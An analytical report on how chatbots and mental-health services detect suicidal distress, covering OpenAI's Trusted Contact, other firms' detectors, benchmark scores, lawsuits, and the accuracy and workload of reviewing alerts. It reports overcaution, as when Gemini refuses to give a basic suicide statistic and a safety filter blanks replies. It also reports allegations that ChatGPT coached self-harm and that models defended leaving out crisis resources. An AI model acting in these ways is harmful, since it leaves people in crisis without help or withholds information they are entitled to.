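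Reviewers can't find users whom the software missed because, according to the help page, they see a conversation only if the user has received the notice. If the software caught 80% of users in serious danger and reviewers confirmed 90% of those cases, the two steps together would identify 72%. If only one in ten users in serious danger had set up a contact, the feature would send an alert for about 7% of all users in serious danger.

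The enrolment rate for Trusted Contact is unknown. A spokesperson told NPR that OpenAI had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. The spokesperson also said the feature didn't yet work in voice chats. When an NPR producer created a new account, ChatGPT didn't mention Trusted Contact. When the producer asked about it by voice, the chatbot at first suggested that the producer might be thinking of another app.

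Enrolment may also be lowest among the people with the least support. Psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who have never opened up about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to sign up. But people in peer support groups told psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues that they would welcome a contact they could choose in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

### Detectors at other companies

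*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), written for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, compares the public documents of six AI developers. All except the Chinese company DeepSeek had a public policy on self-harm, but the developers were less consistent about documenting how they detect it or measure success.

Anthropic's detector has the most clearly documented scope. In a post about users' wellbeing, the company describes a small AI model that scans conversations on Claude.ai and triggers the helpline banner. The model looks for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's formal protocol also covers users who want advice on helping someone else.

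A novelist or a worried friend can therefore trigger the banner even when the detector works correctly. Counting banners would overstate the number of suicidal users, and a PPV for the banner would mean little unless Anthropic specified what counts as a true case. Anthropic says it would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than miss someone, and users can dismiss the banner, which hides it for about two hours.

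Google's chatbot Gemini has two levels of response. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a "Help is available" panel for conversations in which the user may need mental-health information. When Gemini detects signs of a potential suicide or self-harm crisis, it shows a one-touch hotline link that stays visible for the rest of the conversation. The post gives no error rate for either level, so it is unclear how often Gemini mistakes a crisis for a milder need.

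Meta uses detection to alert parents. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), a dedicated AI system looks for chats in which a teenager refers, even subtly, to hurting themselves. Staff review each flagged chat before alerting the parent, but they send the alert even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous, so Meta knowingly accepts some false alarms. Only parents who use Instagram's supervision tools receive the alerts.

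Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult or teenager seems to be at imminent risk. This would be a significant change, because in August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that did so for its chatbot. Meta reports more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in the previous year, but these concerned posts on Facebook and Instagram. The figure doesn't measure how often Meta AI would call for help or how many of the people referred were in danger.

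Less is public about companion apps, which let users talk to invented characters. In December 2024, Character.AI announced that it would point users to help in certain cases where it detected language referencing suicide or self-harm, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). CHAI, a rival app, scans every user message for self-harm content and refuses to reply or substitutes a safer reply, according to its *Urgent Help and Support Services*. It shows crisis information when a user expresses an intention to self-harm. Neither description explains how the software separates a user's own intentions from a character's lines, which may be the hardest part of detection on role-play apps.

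| Service | What the detector looks for | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with Trusted Contact | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious concern | The user, then reviewers, then possibly the contact |
| Claude | Possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm, concern for someone else, or related fiction | The user |
| Gemini | A need for mental-health information, or a potential crisis | The user |
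| Meta AI, for supervised teenagers | Clear or subtle references to hurting oneself | Reviewers, then possibly a parent |
| Character.AI, in 2024 | Language referencing suicide or self-harm | The user |
| CHAI | Self-harm content, or an intention to self-harm | The user |

A false alarm in Claude or Gemini shows the user a helpline number they don't need, but at Meta it could reveal a private conversation topic to a parent. Meta therefore needs a much higher positive predictive value (PPV), or a careful check before it sends an alert.

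### Scores for replies

Most published percentages on chatbots and suicide measure the quality of the chatbots' replies rather than their detection of distress. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real traffic. Without the original rate, readers can't tell whether failures fell from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can grade replies only in conversations it has identified as relevant. If ChatGPT replies less well when users express distress indirectly, and the detector misses those same users, the estimate will leave out many of the worst replies.

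OpenAI's updated model complied with the company's rules 91% of the time on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. In a separate comparison on such conversations, experts found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. Across the company's mental-health reviews, experts agreed on which answers were desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

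The main measure in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is "not_unsafe", for which a language model checks whether a reply contains anything that OpenAI's policies forbid. The updated GPT-5 passed 92.6% of the mental-health tests, compared with 27.3% for the August 2025 version. However, a reply could pass even if the model had not detected the user's distress. OpenAI built the tests around cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary conversations.

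OpenAI came to run similar tests routinely, and its safety checks for GPT-5.1 included mental health and emotional reliance. It ran safety tests on the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because most use happens at those settings. The results are therefore more relevant to everyday chats, but they measure the model and not the monitoring system behind Trusted Contact.

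Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk and in 86% of longer test conversations, and that it refused only 0.075% of harmless requests. These scores measure how Claude responded, not how accurately banners were shown. A low refusal rate doesn't rule out false alarms, because a user could get a helpful answer and an irrelevant banner at the same time.

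In a harder test, Anthropic had Claude take over real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button, so the sample may differ from conversations that users don't share.

### Sensitivity and PPV on real traffic

In these posts and protocols, no company reports its detector's sensitivity or PPV on real conversations. The companies also leave out the thresholds, the number of alerts, the share that reviewers reject, and error rates by age or language. A worldwide average could hide serious problems with particular groups. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* reports that companies at a 2026 workshop named detection across contexts and cultures as one of their main difficulties.

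PPV should be easier to report. OpenAI's and Meta's reviewers already decide whether to act on each flag, much as Cerebral's specialists marked false alarms. The companies could publish the share of flags that reviewers confirm, although Meta would need to count ambiguous cases separately because its reviewers approve those too. For detectors without human review, clinicians could read a random sample of flagged conversations. With a sample of 400, a PPV of 60% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

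Sensitivity takes more work to measure because someone has to look for rare cases among the conversations the detector didn't flag. A company could read fewer of these by sampling heavily from those that scored just below the threshold. It would also need to sample some with very low scores, where people who express distress in unexpected ways are most likely to be.

Privacy is a serious objection to this kind of check, because reviewers would have to read intimate conversations from many people who were never in danger. Trusted Contact's promise not to send unflagged conversations to reviewers protects those people, but it also prevents reviewers from finding missed cases. Companies could instead ask users for permission, as Slingshot did for its audit of Ash, although users who are hiding suicidal thoughts might be the least likely to agree.

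## Outside tests, court cases and users' accounts

Outsiders can't inspect a company's distress detector, but they can ask its chatbot the same question a hundred times. After a user's death, the family can sometimes read the chats. This evidence shows how the chatbot responded, but only indirectly what the software detected.

### Ratings of suicide risk

Elbarbary and colleagues conclude from their review that chatbots agree reasonably well with experts about very low and very high suicide risk, but don't reliably distinguish the levels in between. Two of the main studies behind this conclusion measured quite different things.

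Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) describes a test by Ryan McBain of RAND and colleagues. They wrote 30 questions about suicide, and clinicians rated each one, from very low to very high, for the risk that an answer could help someone attempt suicide. According to 404 Media, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times in October 2024.

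ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all declined every very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude answered every very-low-risk one. ChatGPT also gave direct answers to 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones. Gemini was far more cautious and did not even name the US state with the highest suicide rate.

The clinicians in this study rated questions, not the people asking them. A nurse and a suicidal person can ask the same thing, so the results measure how carefully chatbots handle dangerous information rather than how well they recognise someone in danger. The 9,000 answers also come from an average of only six questions per risk level. If ChatGPT had always refused one of the questions it always answered, the answer rate for that level would have fallen by about 17 points, so the gap between 78% and 73% means little.

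In the second study, *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models’ recognition of veteran suicide risk*, Lauderdale, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) did ask chatbots to rate people. They gave ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini descriptions of four fictional veterans, ten times each, and compared the ratings with those of 42 clinicians from an earlier study. On a scale from 1 to 9, the veteran at highest immediate risk received an average of 8.7 from the clinicians and 8.2 from the chatbots. The veteran at lowest immediate risk received an average of 5.8 from the clinicians and 7.6 from the chatbots.

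These errors, on the highest and lowest of the four cases, are compatible with the review. Clinicians considered the veteran with the lowest risk to be at intermediate risk and the other three at high risk. The large error was therefore on an intermediate case, which fits the review, and half a point at the top of the scale hardly matters. None of the four was at low immediate risk, so the study can't show how chatbots rate someone who is miserable but safe.

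GPT-4o recommended hospital in all 40 of its answers. Lauderdale and colleagues had given the chatbots guidance that people at high immediate risk usually need inpatient care, which makes this less alarming, but it is still worrying that GPT-4o never recommended anything else.

Elbarbary and colleagues also report that none of 29 commercial mental-health chatbots responded adequately to a suicidal crisis, while a chatbot built on a crisis-intervention framework scored highly on six measures. They conclude that clinical design matters more than the underlying technology. That is plausible, but the two results come from different tests, and the six measures included ease of use and satisfaction.

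### Recognition and referral

More recent tests use whole conversations. The company Mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and ran them on six leading models. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

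In October 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), an article in TIME, described new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. The research is very probably *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. *DistressBench* reports the same pattern in 25 models.

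Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations. For each conversation, they also revised and finalised a model's draft list of what a good reply should do. Three language models then judged the replies against these lists. Their majority verdicts agreed with individual clinicians' verdicts at an average kappa of 0.73, compared with 0.64 between clinicians.

Each model went through the full set three times. In 36,337 conversations, the final reply met every criterion for recognising the crisis. Of those replies, 12,824 (35.3%) left out at least one recommended step towards help, such as naming a specific crisis service.

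This figure is easy to misread. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the incomplete cases and found that the models had named a crisis line or emergency service in 77% of them. Voss (2026), however, writes in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* that in about 35% of conversations the models recognised a suicidal user but "did not direct them to a hotline". The table uses Rein and colleagues' sample to estimate how often help was missing altogether, assuming that every reply without a missed step offered some way to reach a person.

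| Outcome | Per 1,000 fully recognised crises |
|---|---|
| Missed at least one recommended step | 353 |
| No route to human help in the final reply | 64 |
| No route adequate to the risk | 28 |
| No route to human help at all | 19 |

The models' ability to spot distress is also less certain than the TIME report suggests. The 36,337 conversations are about 68% of the roughly 53,500 that could have counted, so in about a third of cases the reply missed at least one recognition criterion. Some of those replies may have been fine, since the clinicians agreed less about recognition than about anything else, partly because they hadn't settled whether a reply must name the distress or can just show that the model noticed it.

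Rein and colleagues also showed models a reply that met a criterion their own reply had missed, and asked which was better without telling them the criterion. The models mostly chose their own. When the missing item was a source of help, 39% of their explanations explicitly defended leaving it out. Leaving it out may sometimes be right, for example if a user has just described a bad experience with a hotline. The study does not settle that clinical question, so part of the 35.3% could be disagreement about good care rather than failure to provide it.

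Replies were about as complete when the user was planning self-harm (an average score of 70%) as when the user was already acting (72%). The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88%, but its typical reply was 747 words, more than twice the median for all the models. A longer reply has more chances to satisfy a checklist, but someone in crisis may not read it to the end. Adjusting for length moved Muse Spark from first place to seventh.

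### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In October they amended the suit to allege intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, according to a *News Alert* (2025) from their side.

In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image, and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. It flagged 181 of these with more than 50% confidence, and 23 with more than 90%. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that the user was 16.

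The lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the company could have ended chats or sent messages to human reviewers. On the day he died, the boy uploaded a photograph of his preparations, and the software allegedly scored it at 0% for self-harm risk.

These are allegations. The lawyers present the scores as records from the time, but in the passage about the flags they don't explain how they obtained them. OpenAI offers its moderation software to outside developers, so someone could have run the chats through it after the boy's death. The scores would then show what the software could recognise, but not what OpenAI's systems recorded while he was alive.

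If the scores do date from the time, the threshold wasn't the main problem. Even a rule that ignored everything below 90% would have given OpenAI 23 occasions to act. The final photograph suggests that software that assesses each item separately can also miss what months of earlier messages make obvious. Counting flags per week might have caught the change, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how many users in no danger would have reached the same count.

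OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing in November 2025, it said that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

The flags and the referrals could both be real. If ChatGPT urged him to get help more than 100 times, it must have often detected signs of danger. The dispute is then mostly about what else ChatGPT told him, what OpenAI should have done with the warnings, and whether any of it caused his death. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* reports that ChatGPT couldn't alert a real person to an imminent risk at the time.

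The two sides also disagree about what a safe reply would be. The family's lawyers allege that OpenAI removed a safeguard in May 2024, when it replaced outright refusals to discuss self-harm with an instruction to help users "feel heard and understood" and not quit the conversation. Rein and colleagues argue that a poor refusal can discourage people from seeking help. A chatbot can also withhold dangerous information and try to involve another person without refusing to talk.

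### Sophie Rottenberg

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a case that never went to court. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and she had begun to use the word "depression". But her parents, best friend and therapist did not know she was suicidal.

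She had told ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist called Harry. Months after her death, her best friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of these conversations. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a trained person, which these tools don't provide.

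Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. That may be true, but one case isn't enough to establish it. Many people with suicidal thoughts tell nobody, so Rottenberg might have stayed silent without ChatGPT too. The log shows that she told ChatGPT things that her therapist didn't know and could have used. OpenAI introduced its Trusted Contact feature 15 months later, and it could have helped only if she had chosen to enrol.

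### What can be learned from lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in state court. They allege that ChatGPT coaches users, including teenagers, to harm themselves and others, reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards. Florida had already sued in June, and the company faces dozens of private suits.

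AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states are suing under consumer protection laws and accuse OpenAI of deceiving adults as well as hurting children. A court could therefore find that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety without deciding how accurately its software detects distress.

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a particular failure can happen, and engineers can then test for it. But lawsuits can't show how often it happens, because they leave out anyone whose family never found the chats or decided not to sue. Rottenberg's parents didn't sue, and they found the log months after she died, only because a friend asked.

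Counting deaths among users doesn't show how many the chatbot caused. In 2022, the US suicide rate was 14.2 per 100,000 people, according to Elbarbary and colleagues. If 100 million Americans used ChatGPT and had the average risk, about 14,200 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would probably have mentioned their distress to it. To estimate its effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who didn't use it, or compare different versions of the chatbot.

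Users' reports of benefit need the same caution. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, 3% (about 30 people) said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Their accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but the survey couldn't include anyone who had died and may have missed people who disliked the app and stopped using it. Elbarbary and colleagues rated the survey's risk of bias as a high concern.

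### False alarms and monitoring

Court cases reveal little about people whom software wrongly treats as suicidal. Someone who gets an unnecessary hotline number probably ignores the message and has no reason to sue. A mistaken call to a parent or the police could do real harm, but it may not leave a public record either.

The tests do include some overreactions. Gemini's refusal to give a basic public-health statistic would frustrate a student, and following GPT-4o's advice could put a person in hospital unnecessarily. One model in the DistressBench study returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, which Rein and colleagues attribute to a poorly targeted safety filter. It returned no text in 34.2% of conversations with a pattern of escalation, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

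All of this comes from simulated users, who can't report how a false alarm affected them. A company could ask people who received a crisis message whether it was warranted, whether they felt embarrassed or cared for, and whether they wrote less openly afterwards. The last question matters most, because a detector has less evidence to work with if its messages make people guarded.

Some people would probably become guarded if they thought a stranger might read their conversations. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that many people feel they would burden others with their struggles, while a chatbot is free, always available and doesn't judge. The possibility of a human reader would remove some of that appeal. Shelby Rowe, a suicide-prevention expert quoted by eWeek, warns that human moderation would raise privacy concerns. Even people who would welcome having a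 trusted contact they chose might object to monitoring they hadn't agreed to.

### Acting on a flag

Detecting distress protects users only if a suitable response follows. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line to Sophie Rottenberg and, by OpenAI's account, repeatedly urged Adam Raine to seek help, but it couldn't connect either of them with a trained person. Even a good referral won't help if the user doesn't follow it, and Voss reports that Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line has said it is uncertain who does.

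Since 2017, REACH VET, a programme for US veterans, has searched health records for 61 risk factors and flagged the 0.1% of veterans at highest estimated risk. A clinician who already treats the veteran then gets in touch. Lauderdale and colleagues cite an evaluation in which suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions fell substantially, while more veterans kept appointments and made safety plans. Deaths by suicide didn't change, though the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

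REACH VET would be hard to copy in a general chatbot. It uses medical records rather than chats, can take up to two weeks to identify someone, and relies on clinicians who know the patient. A chatbot company can flag a message within seconds, but it usually can't call on a clinician who knows the user.

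## Expert review before and after deployment

Mental-health professionals can examine a distress classifier before a service deploys it, and staff can read its alerts afterward. Whether these reviews protect anyone depends mostly on what the reviewers look at and how many alerts they have to read.

### What reviewers have to check

An expert who reads twenty sample outputs and finds them sensible has checked very little. A fuller review covers seven things, and each can reveal a different kind of fault.

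Two guidelines for reporting medical AI research cover much of the information that reviewers need. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items to report in studies that develop or test a prediction model. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022), known as DECIDE-AI, applies to the next stage, when a system first affects patients' care.

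| What to check | Fault it can reveal | Related reporting item |
|---|---|---|
| Label definitions | One word covering different states | TRIPOD+AI: definition of the outcome, and who judged it |
| A sample of the training text, including synthetic items | Wrong labels, giveaway phrases, stereotyped distress | TRIPOD+AI: data sources and how representative they are |
| Errors by class and by group | Failures that an average hides | TRIPOD+AI: results for key subgroups |
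| The threshold | Too many misses, or more alerts than staff can read | TRIPOD+AI: reasons for the threshold |
| The action each label triggers | A weak flag with serious consequences | DECIDE-AI: workflow, and who makes the final decision |
| A silent trial on live traffic | Test data unlike real messages | TRIPOD+AI: differences between development and test data |
| Monitoring after launch | Changes in users, software or staff behaviour | DECIDE-AI: modifications, errors, and agreement between users and the system |

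Neither guideline sets a standard for accuracy or safety, and both papers warn that following the guideline doesn't show that a study is good. Vasey and colleagues explain that a team can satisfy the item on how users improve with practice by saying it never studied this and giving a reason. Reviewers can use the guidelines to find gaps, but someone still has to decide which gaps matter.

### Definitions and training text

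Reviewers should start with the definitions. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026), a paper on Supportiv, a US company that runs anonymous group chats for peer support, distinguishes "active" from "passive" suicidal thoughts. Its introduction defines "active" as having a specific plan, but chat moderators classed users as active if they said they wanted to kill themselves right now or could not commit to staying safe. An appendix of examples for the company's AI model lists "Thoughts are overtaking me" as active and "Life makes me feel lost" as passive, although neither mentions death. A clinician would probably notice these inconsistencies within minutes.

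Reviewers should label a random sample of the training text without seeing the intended labels. The psychiatrists who gave SynSym's synthetic statements almost perfect ratings knew which symptom each one was supposed to express. If reviewers find no faults in 300 random messages, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the messages are faulty (the limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size). Rare labels need closer attention. PsyDefConv's training data had only 28 examples of "Needs More Information", so a reviewer could read them all.

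Reviewers should also check whether the same people appear in the training and test data. Collins and colleagues define test data as having no such overlap, a condition the PsyDefDetect contest did not meet.

### Small groups and a puzzling threshold

Swaminathan and colleagues tested their crisis detector separately on Cerebral patients aged 18 to 21, who might use different slang. It missed only one of about 40 crises, but the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 87% to 99.9%, so the true rate could be as bad as one miss in eight. At the same accuracy, ten months of data would narrow the interval to about three percentage points. The paper lists patients' gender but gives no separate results for men and women.

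The paper's reported threshold is inconsistent with its results. The median score of non-crisis messages in the live test was 0.019, above the reported threshold of 0.01. If both figures are right, the model should have flagged more than 4,600 of the 9,266 non-crisis messages that passed the phrase filter, rather than about 270. Perhaps the live system used a higher threshold than the paper reports. Only a reviewer with access to the software could check the setting.

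### Silent trials and monitoring

In a silent trial, the classifier runs on live messages but staff don't see its output. This shows how it handles the mix of messages the service actually receives, which may differ from the test data.

Cerebral's earlier test data were very different from its live traffic. When the team labelled 596 randomly chosen messages that had passed the phrase filter, only 17 were crises. To find more, they added 606 messages patients had sent in the week before a known crisis, and 60% of these were crises. On test messages drawn from this mixture, specificity was 12%, compared with 97% in live use. The test made the detector look much worse than it was, but a test full of easy non-crisis messages would have made it look better than it was.

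Swaminathan and colleagues plausibly suggest that messages from the days before a crisis are unusually hard to classify. They also randomly removed non-crisis messages from the live data until crises were as common as in the earlier test, and report that AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.82. The drop is strange because removing non-crisis messages at random shouldn't change AUC much.

A silent trial also provides better reference labels, because staff can't be swayed by flags they haven't seen. But staff may overlook a person in danger whom the classifier has flagged. A service can reduce this risk by having a separate clinician read the flags during the trial and step in when necessary.

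After launch, reviewers need to repeat many of these checks. They should keep a record of each software version, because a yearly average can hide a bad update. Supportiv, for example, retrained its model whenever monitoring found errors, so its figures for 2024 may combine several versions. Reviewers should also read some chats that the classifier did not flag, or they will find only its false alarms and not the distress it missed.

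### How far experts agree

Na and colleagues asked a professor of psychiatry and a doctoral student to rate 45 analyses by DMRS Co-Pilot, the program that suggested defence levels to the PsyDefConv annotators. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the analyses an average of 4.44 for plausibility, with slightly more for evidence (4.62) and slightly less for insight (4.40). The reviewers therefore seemed mildly favourable overall, but in 42% of cases their ratings differed by three points or more on at least one of these qualities.

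The two reviewers' plausibility ratings differed by 2.22 points on average and were within one point 38% of the time. Two people picking numbers from 1 to 7 at random would differ by 2.29 points on average and be within one point 39% of the time. The reviewers presumably weren't guessing. If one was much stricter than the other, they could have ranked the analyses similarly and still differed this much. Either way, the average rating of 4.44 is a poor guide to whether a particular clinician would accept a particular analysis.

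OpenAI calls its clinicians' 71% to 77% agreement on chatbot replies "fair" reliability, but how far that agreement exceeds chance depends on how many replies the clinicians approved. If each clinician approved half of them, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each approved 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

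The most detailed study of such disagreement is *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four AI models on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Reliability was measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between the replies. The ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies involving hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least about those involving ADHD.

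The psychiatrists disagreed less than these ICCs make it seem. On the five-point scales, a typical rating was only about half a point from the three psychiatrists' average. ICC can be low when most replies deserve similar ratings, because there is little real variation to detect. But reviewers need to pick out the few dangerous replies, and the ICCs suggest that these psychiatrists would often pick different ones.

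Jafari and colleagues argue that further discussion wouldn't resolve the psychiatrists' disagreement, because each applied a coherent clinical philosophy. One gave 92% of the replies a 2 for boundaries, since they seldom reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. A form that asked about the reminder and the suggestion separately could remove much of this disagreement. The psychiatrists might still disagree about whether the reminder is necessary, but the service could then decide that openly instead of averaging their scores.

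The evidence for coherent philosophies also has a problem. The paper says that the strictest psychiatrist saw the most potential harm, with average harm ratings above 4.7 out of 5. But its methods section defines 5 as the best score on every scale, and the replies are unlikely to have been almost as harmful as possible. If 5 meant safest, this psychiatrist saw the least harm.

Agreement between reviewers depends a lot on what they are asked to judge. Two experts in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) rated 60 examples of emotional support and reached a kappa of 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and only 0.40 for endorsement. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement about replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Its raters used criteria that clinicians had helped write, but they were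 apparently not specialists, since the paper leaves the use of specialists to future work. Clear criteria may therefore matter as much as clinical training.

Averaging ratings from several reviewers also improves reliability. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), which used simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, the ICC on four scales was 0.20 to 0.26 for a single expert and 0.79 to 0.84 for averaged ratings. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). With the overall figure of 0.269 from Jafari and colleagues, three reviewers reach 0.525 and nine reach 0.77. A service could perhaps have nine clinicians rate a sample before launch, but it could not have nine read every alert.

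Most of these studies concern the quality of replies or analyses rather than a seeker's state. People seem to agree more about whether a message needs attention. Cerebral's three trained labellers agreed completely on 92.8% of 300 messages. But the experts who rated krisenchat transcripts agreed much less about which seekers were at high risk than about which were at low risk.

Jafari and colleagues recommend treating disagreement among experts as a reason for more cautious handling or human review. Such disagreement supports asking the seeker a question more than it supports calling the police, since some of the experts would not have thought the seeker was in danger.

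### Supportiv and Cerebral in use

Supportiv puts up to five users in a chat with a trained moderator who has no clinical qualification. When the classifier flags a message, the moderator decides whether to ask the company's safety questions. Users whom the moderator considers at immediate risk are removed from the chat and shown a page of crisis services.

| Chats in 2024 | Moderator identified suicidal thoughts | Moderator did not |
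|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12,602 | 14,735 |
| Not flagged | 1,799 | 140,666 |

The model had a sensitivity of 87.5%, a specificity of 90.5% and a positive predictive value of 46.1%. It missed 1,799 chats with users who had suicidal thoughts, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the users it cleared truly had none. Moderators caught those cases because they follow every chat. A service whose staff read only flagged chats would have missed them.

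The abstract reports suicidal thoughts in 3.19% of chats, but that figure is the number of cases divided by the number of user visits. The counts in the table give 8.5%. The difference matters when planning a similar service, because at a base rate of 3.19% the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of only about 23%.

The accuracy figures also depend on reference labels from moderators who could see the model's flags. The model flagged the chat before the moderator began the safety questions in 81% of active cases and 78% of passive ones, so the flag may have influenced the label. As at Cerebral, a case that both the model and the staff missed counted as a correct negative. All the authors are current or former Supportiv employees, and they acknowledge the need for independent validation.

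In active cases, moderators began the safety questions an average of 71 seconds after the flag. Crisis resources followed an average of 245 seconds after the last question, with a standard deviation of 557 seconds, so some users must have waited far longer than four minutes. According to the paper, moderators and peers often kept talking with the user during this time. The study did not include a comparison with chats that had no classifier, so it can't show how much time the flags saved.

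Cerebral's 2022 trial used a much simpler model, but its results show the sources of delay more clearly. The daily median time from a patient's message to the alert was 8 to 11 minutes, and a specialist typically dealt with the alert within another minute. Most of the delay therefore came from the software, which ran only every ten minutes. Running it more often would probably have saved more time than hiring more specialists. However, the trial measured time only until the specialist marked the alert, which might have been well before anyone reached the patient.

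The trial's count of missed crises is uncertain. One table lists 28 crises among the messages that the phrase filter rejected, but the paper's analysis of misses includes only four. If the filter missed all 28, the system's sensitivity was about 93% instead of the reported 97.5%.

### Reviewer workload

A service can estimate the number of alerts from four figures:

Alerts = messages × base rate × sensitivity ÷ PPV

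For Cerebral's trial month, this is 102,471 × 0.0055 × 0.975 ÷ 0.66, or about 833 alerts. The table assumes that reviewing an alert takes five minutes and that alerts arrive at random times. It also includes lower PPVs, assuming the number of true alerts stays at about 550.

| PPV | Alerts a month | False alarms | Hours of review | Chance that another alert arrives during a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
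| 66% | 833 | 283 | 69 | 9% |
| 46% | 1,195 | 645 | 100 | 13% |
| 10% | 5,495 | 4,945 | 458 | 46% |

At a PPV of 66%, the reviews take less than half of one person's working month. But keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. Most of the staffing cost therefore comes from keeping someone available, and a moderate number of extra false alarms adds little to it. At a PPV of 10%, however, alerts would often have to wait until the reviewer was free.

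Reviewing alerts from a general chatbot would take much more work. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a chatbot received 10 million messages a day with the same share showing these signs, a detector with Cerebral's reported sensitivity and false-alarm rate would produce about 4,900 true alerts and 27,800 false ones daily. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 340 people working eight-hour shifts. Trusted Contact's reviewers avoid most of this load because they see only conversations from enrolled users.

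### Alert fatigue and deference

A reviewer who has just dismissed nine false alarms may read the tenth alert less carefully. Hospital staff call this alert fatigue. If reviewers wrongly dismissed 10% of true alerts, a classifier with 97.5% sensitivity would lead to action in only about 88% of crises.

Cerebral's system would have hidden this kind of error, because a crisis that a specialist wrongly dismissed with a click would have counted as a false alarm by the software. Swaminathan and colleagues examined the crises the model missed, but not the alerts specialists rejected. They also note that the company could use the clicks to retrain the model, which might teach it to ignore similar messages. To detect fatigue, a second clinician could review a random sample of dismissed alerts without knowing the original decision, and the service could compare mistakes made early and late in a shift.

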